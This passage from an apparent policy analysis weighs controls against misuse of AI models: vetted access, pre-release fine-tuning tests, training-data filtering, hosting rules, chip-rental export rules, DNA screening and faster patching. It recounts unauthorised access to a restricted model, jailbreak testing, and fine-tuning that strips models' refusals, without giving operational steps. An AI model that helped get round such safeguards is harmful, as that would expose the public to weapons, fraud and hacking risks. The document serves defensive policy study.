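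A wide programme is more useful to the volunteers who maintain open-source software, and antirez worried that restrictions would leave them out. But each extra account is one more that somebody could steal or lend. If each account has a one-in-1,000 chance per year of reaching an unauthorised person, the chance of this happening at least once in a year is 4% with 40 accounts and 86% with 2,000.

The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* relays a Bloomberg report that members of a private Discord channel gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. They used the login of a member who worked as a contractor for Anthropic, together with information from a data leak at Mercor, an AI start-up. The group built simple websites with the model and did not attack anyone. Anthropic had found no sign that they had reached its own systems.

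The group was small and seems to have needed only modest skill, so the case resembles the scenario of two teenagers. The failure was much less serious than a theft of weights, because Anthropic could end the group's access by closing the account.

Identity checks also establish who applicants are much more reliably than what they intend to do. The two Kaikatsu Club suspects and the alleged leader of the South Korean group all had competition results or work experience that would have made them look like promising defenders. Vetting does little to detect carelessness, and an approved user with honest intentions can still run an agent in a badly sealed test, as the developers themselves did in 2026.

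People who fail the vetting can still try to get past the safeguards on the general version. Claims Journal (2026) reports that Anthropic paid outside testers to try this with Fable 5. In more than 1,000 hours they found no universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that defeats the safeguards across many kinds of request. That is a good result, but the public can spend far more hours trying. If testers needed 1,000 hours on average to find such a method, a test of that length would miss it 37% of the time. If ten thousand equally skilled users then tried for an hour each, at least one would almost certainly find it, though most users would be less skilled than the testers.

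The test also provides no evidence about narrower methods that work for one type of question. The Singapore Consensus, by Bengio and colleagues, is more critical of the industry's record. It says models with strong biological and chemical abilities have reached the public with safeguards that people can consistently get around.

A developer that can cut off attackers' access to a model can also cut off defenders. The American export directive of June 2026 led Anthropic to shut down its newest models, but only some Mythos users lost access. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some early testers, including the security company Dragos and the network equipment maker Cisco, kept the preview version. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lost its access. Defenders who rely on a closed model therefore depend on its developer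 and the developer's government, a drawback of vetted access that open weights avoid.

### Testing a model before publishing it

A developer that plans to publish a model's weights has only one chance, before release, to find out what other people could do with them. The most informative test is to act as an attacker would. OpenAI did this in 2025 by fine-tuning gpt-oss for harm, and found that the altered versions stayed below its threshold for high capability.

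Zhang reports that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below o3, then OpenAI's frontier closed model, on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting in biology. The best models scored within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. OpenAI accepted that publishing the weights could add some new biological capability. But DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, which anyone could already download, scored about the same as gpt-oss. This is a reasonable argument that the release added little risk, but as with other arguments of this kind, many small increases can add up to a large one.

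Worst-case testing applies both to altering an open-weight model and to building an agent on a downloaded one. It is one of the few controls that could help as much with careless groups as with malicious ones. A developer can check whether fine-tuning for ordinary, harmless purposes weakens the model's safety training, and can warn users or fix the problem before releasing the model.

A reassuring test result is weaker evidence than an alarming one. If testers fail to make a model dangerous, they have shown only that they couldn't do it with their own budget and the methods they knew. Released weights stay in circulation while methods improve. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". In the same month Anthropic said it could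 not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model, might help moderately well-resourced state programmes to develop weapons of mass destruction. A company that can't rule this out has more reason to hesitate if it is about to release the model's weights, because it will then lose control of the model.

Staged release can make up for some of this. Casper and colleagues recommend giving partial access before publishing the weights, so that the developer can see how people use the model and change its safeguards or its plans. This only helps if the developer is willing to stop partway through the release. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, and Z.AI did something similar with GLM-5.3.

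No common standard sets out when a developer should withhold a model, so nobody can use one to stop a release. Özcan and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that one company can freely publish, after minimal evaluation, a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Zhang adds that governments recognise withholding the weights as one of the strongest safeguards available, but have no clear procedure for deciding when a developer should do it. Testing therefore protects the public only when developers do it and act on the results, and the pair can download a model from a developer who doesn't.

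### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Models get most of their knowledge from the first and most expensive stage of training, and that knowledge is hard to remove afterwards. So it makes sense to take dangerous material out of the data before training starts. Every copy of the weights then includes this safeguard. The Singapore Consensus calls careful selection of training data the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove after release.

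The best evidence on filtering training data comes from biology. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered a model's training text in several stages. Casper and colleagues, whose paper shares an author with that study, report that such filtering can greatly reduce a model's knowledge of biological threats and that the reduction resists later tampering. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model, but it also removed many harmless documents.

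If a billion documents include 10,000 dangerous ones, a filter that catches 99% of these and wrongly discards 1% of the rest will let 100 dangerous documents through and remove about 10 million harmless ones. A small model might learn little from 100 documents. Larger models need fewer examples to learn something, and nobody yet knows whether they will require much stricter filters.

Casper and colleagues note that one attempt to filter training data, for gpt-oss, was also ineffective. They suspect that success depends on details that developers often keep private, such as how much data they removed. A developer may discover that its filter was too weak only after a long training run, and would then have to retrain the model from the beginning. The filter also has to work in every language the model learns from.

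The method seems to work best when a developer removes a whole scientific field. It works less well for narrow topics and for behaviors such as using abusive language or answering harmful requests. A biology filter would therefore not have prevented GPT-4chan.

Filtering training data is harder for hacking than for biology. An engineer who repairs a flaw needs to understand how an attacker would use it, so the same documents teach both attack and defence. A model trained without them would be worse at defence and probably at programming in general. Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether filtering can limit abilities so closely tied to useful ones. Thorough filtering looks impractical for most general-purpose models, because programming is one of their main uses and many customers pay for it.

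Filtering limits the information built into a model, but a user can still give it documents that fill part of the gap. A determined person with the right papers could do this. It would be much harder for a novice, who may not know which papers matter. If Zhang, Knight and colleagues are right that much of the benefit of AI in their computer trial came from finding the right source, filtering removes the help that novices need most.

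Developers have also tried to protect models after training, either by making them forget dangerous knowledge (unlearning) or by training them further so that harmful fine-tuning takes longer. The results so far are modest. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so these methods can only make removing the safeguards slower and more expensive.

Making a model more expensive to alter deters some people. If a safeguard raised the cost from $200 to $20,000, the pair could no longer afford it. But they could still download a version that a richer group had altered, so such a safeguard has to stop the best-funded group that is willing to share its altered model.

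### Websites that host models and code

Most people who want an open-weight model get it from Hugging Face, which offered more than 200,000 text-generation models in mid-2025, according to Özcan and colleagues. For agent and training code, they usually go to GitHub, which Microsoft owns. Both sites restrict what people may post. Hugging Face has long banned sexual material involving children and sexual content made without the consent of the people in it. GitHub lets security researchers publish code that shows how an attack would work, but forbids using the site to support an ongoing attack.

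The sites enforce these rules mainly after publication, in response to complaints and automatic scans. They can add a warning, restrict access or take the material down, depending on how serious the problem is. Neither site tests what a newly uploaded model can do. Even if a sound test cost only $2,000, the price assumed earlier, testing 200,000 models would cost $400 million.

The rules also leave out much of what worries people about altered models. Hugging Face still hosts the thousands of altered models that Casper counted there, which suggests that it does not treat the loss of refusals as a violation in itself. One reason to allow such models is that novelists and safety researchers use them too, but the malicious pair could probably post theirs without hiding what it does.

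Hosts can affect any route that ends with somebody publishing weights or code, but they have no influence over a person who builds something and keeps it private. Speed matters a great deal when hosts act. People were downloading gpt-oss-120b more than three million times a month, or about 4,000 times an hour. If a host removed an equally popular dangerous model after a day, people would already have downloaded it about 100,000 times. Some of these downloads would be repeats, but somebody could post the model elsewhere from a single surviving copy. Copies of both GPT-4chan and LLaMA outlasted attempts to remove them.

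Removal still deters casual users, and it stops careless developers from unknowingly building products on a model with a known fault. Hosts could easily do more to help careless publishers, for example by running a short automatic test on each altered model and telling the uploader if it refuses far fewer requests than the original. The careless pair would then learn that their contract-drafting model had lost its safety training, and they would have a reason to fix it.

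Licences are a weaker control. A developer can publish weights under a licence that forbids certain uses, but it cannot see who breaks the terms. Meta's licence prohibited military use, and Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that the Chinese military used Meta's models anyway. Casper and colleagues put more hope in tools that trace an altered model back to its origin. These tools could help investigators after an attack if they obtain the model, but would not stop anyone from downloading it.

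### Companies that rent out chips

Someone who trains or alters a large model usually rents the chips, so the company that owns them can question the customer. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers (Justia, 2024). Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* explains that the companies would also have had to report any foreign customer whose work could produce a large AI model with potentially dangerous abilities. Neither requirement would have applied to Americans renting chips in the United States.

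The department's interim rule, released on 16 November 2026 and effective three days later, took a different approach to the loophole for rented chips. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the department had previously advised that providing computing power was a service outside its export rules.

Under the new rule, a chip supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", an official measure of how fast a group of chips can calculate, and linked data centres are counted together. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that this limit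 equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips.

The supplier also has to find out how the data centre checks its customers. If the data centre won't provide enough information, the government will presume that the supplier knew about any forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A data centre abroad also needs permission if it starts using chips it already owns for a restricted customer, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

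The rule is a considerable change because it makes overseas companies responsible for knowing who uses their machines. It is too new to judge how well it works, but an earlier case suggests that enforcement will be difficult. Lau and colleagues report that Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer in Singapore, over suspected smuggling. The department added the company to its list of restricted companies only on 23 November 2026. Nvidia has since said that some overseas cloud companies must verify where its chips are, though a chip's location doesn't show who is using it.

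Under the limit, a Chinese company could also train a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 in about 116 days. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, and 750 of the pair's chips carry out 3 × 10^17 operations a second at the speed assumed earlier.

No one would notice the pair under this rule, because they are not a foreign company and their job is tiny. With $5,000 they can rent eight chips for 13 days, which is about 1% of the limit. If they rented 750 chips at once, their money would run out after three hours and 20 minutes. Thousands of students and start-ups buy similar amounts of computing, and the cloud company could identify a harmful job only by inspecting its customers' data, which many customers would refuse to allow.

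For these reasons, customer checks mostly affect the training of large models from scratch, which costs millions of dollars. A simple identity check on every customer would still do some good with smaller jobs, because it would give the police a name to follow up. It would be less useful against people like the three Japanese boys who opened phone lines in other people's names, and it would not make careless customers more careful.

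### Sellers of made-to-order DNA

Some of the materials for a biological attack come from a fairly small number of companies. Laboratories order custom-made DNA from commercial suppliers. A firm that screens orders compares each requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and checks whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. If something looks wrong, the firm asks questions or refuses the order.

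This control applies whichever AI model the customer used, and even if they used none. It therefore covers all four routes, including an altered model on somebody's own computer that no developer, host or cloud company can see. That makes it unusually valuable when capable open-weight models are available, but only against biological attacks that involve buying DNA.

No public experiment shows how often screening would stop a real attacker, and the expert panel of Williams and colleagues assessed screening only in combination with other measures. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues gives indirect support for screening, since few of the novices finished the core tasks even with their materials supplied. People who first had to get past a seller's checks would presumably do worse.

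Governments have mostly encouraged screening rather than required it. An American framework of April 2024 told researchers with federal funding to buy only from sellers that screen orders. It did not cover people spending their own money. President Trump ordered a revision of the framework in May 2025. British guidance of October 2024 asked sellers to screen orders but did not require it. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed making screening compulsory as part of a new law on biotechnology.

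When screening is voluntary, a DNA seller that skips it can be cheaper and faster, because checks cost money and delay orders. An attacker needs only one such seller, so if 90% of firms screen, the protection is much less than 90%. This is why the Singapore Consensus calls for screening across the global supply chain. Laboratories with machines that make DNA can avoid sellers' checks altogether, unless the manufacturers build similar checks into the machines. Screening against a list of known dangers can also miss an unfamiliar sequence that does the same harm, which may happen more often as AI gets better at biological design.

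Screening also does little to prevent accidents. A qualified scientist with a good reason for an order will receive it, and may still handle the result carelessly.

### Repairing software faster

Hackers don't need to order materials, so no supplier can stop them. The nearest equivalent is to repair software before they can attack it. This too works whatever model the attacker has, and it protects against runaway agents as well as criminals, since both get in through the same flaws.

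AI has made it more urgent to fix software flaws quickly. When a software company publishes a fix, it also reveals that a flaw existed, and attackers try to identify the flaw before everyone has updated. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Mythos took 31 minutes to write a working attack on an already disclosed flaw in the core of Windows. The open-weight GLM-5.3 has done similar work with Firefox.

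Suppose that each week, half of the computers that still lack a security fix install it. If attackers need two weeks to prepare, three-quarters of the computers are fixed before the first attack, and the average computer is exposed for about two and a half days. If AI lets attackers prepare within an hour, the average exposure rises to ten days. But if half of the remaining computers installed the fix each day instead of each week, the average would fall to under a day and a half. Faster updates can therefore more than make up for faster attacks, although many computers would still be exposed on the first day.

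Dealing with software flaws is now harder than finding them. The Singapore Consensus reports that new AI abilities have abruptly increased the number of flaws found in some critical software by more than 1,000%, or over elevenfold. A volunteer team that could just keep up with ten reports a month would now receive more than 110, and its backlog would grow by more than 100 every month.

Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announces a fund of $35 million in credits for organisations that repair open-source software or automate that work. Spread over 10,000 projects, the fund would provide $3,500 each. That would pay for a good deal of scanning, and AI can also suggest repairs, but someone still has to check that a repair doesn't break anything.

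Some equipment, such as the cameras and routers that Mirai took over, never gets updates. Updates also wouldn't have stopped the attacker AWS described, who relied on weak passwords to get into firewalls.

### Which routes remain open

Once someone has downloaded a capable model and can run it on their own hardware, developers, hosts and chip companies can't stop them from using or altering the model or an agent built on it. DNA screening and software repairs may still prevent a biological attack or a break-in, but they have no effect on fraud or on sexual images of children, which a person can produce on a home computer. The table has two columns for agents because the controls on closed models don't apply to downloaded ones.

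| Control | Training from nothing | Altering an open-weight model | Agent on a closed model | Agent on a downloaded model | Spreading leaked weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarding weights | No | No | No | No | Yes, until a theft |
| Vetted access | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Testing before publication | No | Only before the weights are out | No | Only before the weights are out | No |
| Filtering training data | No | Partly, for biology | Partly, for biology | Partly, for biology | Partly, for biology |
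| Rules of hosting sites | Slow the spread of a published model | Slow the spread of a published model | Slow the spread of published code | Slow the spread of published code | Slow the spread of copies |
| Checks by chip companies | Very large jobs for certain foreign companies | No, the job is too small | No | No | No |
| DNA screening | Biology only | Biology only | Biology only | Biology only | Biology only |
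| Faster software repairs | Hacking only | Hacking only | Hacking only | Hacking only | Hacking only |
| Any control on fraud or abuse images made privately at home | None | None once the weights are out | Yes, the developer's safeguards | None once the weights are out | None once the weights are out |
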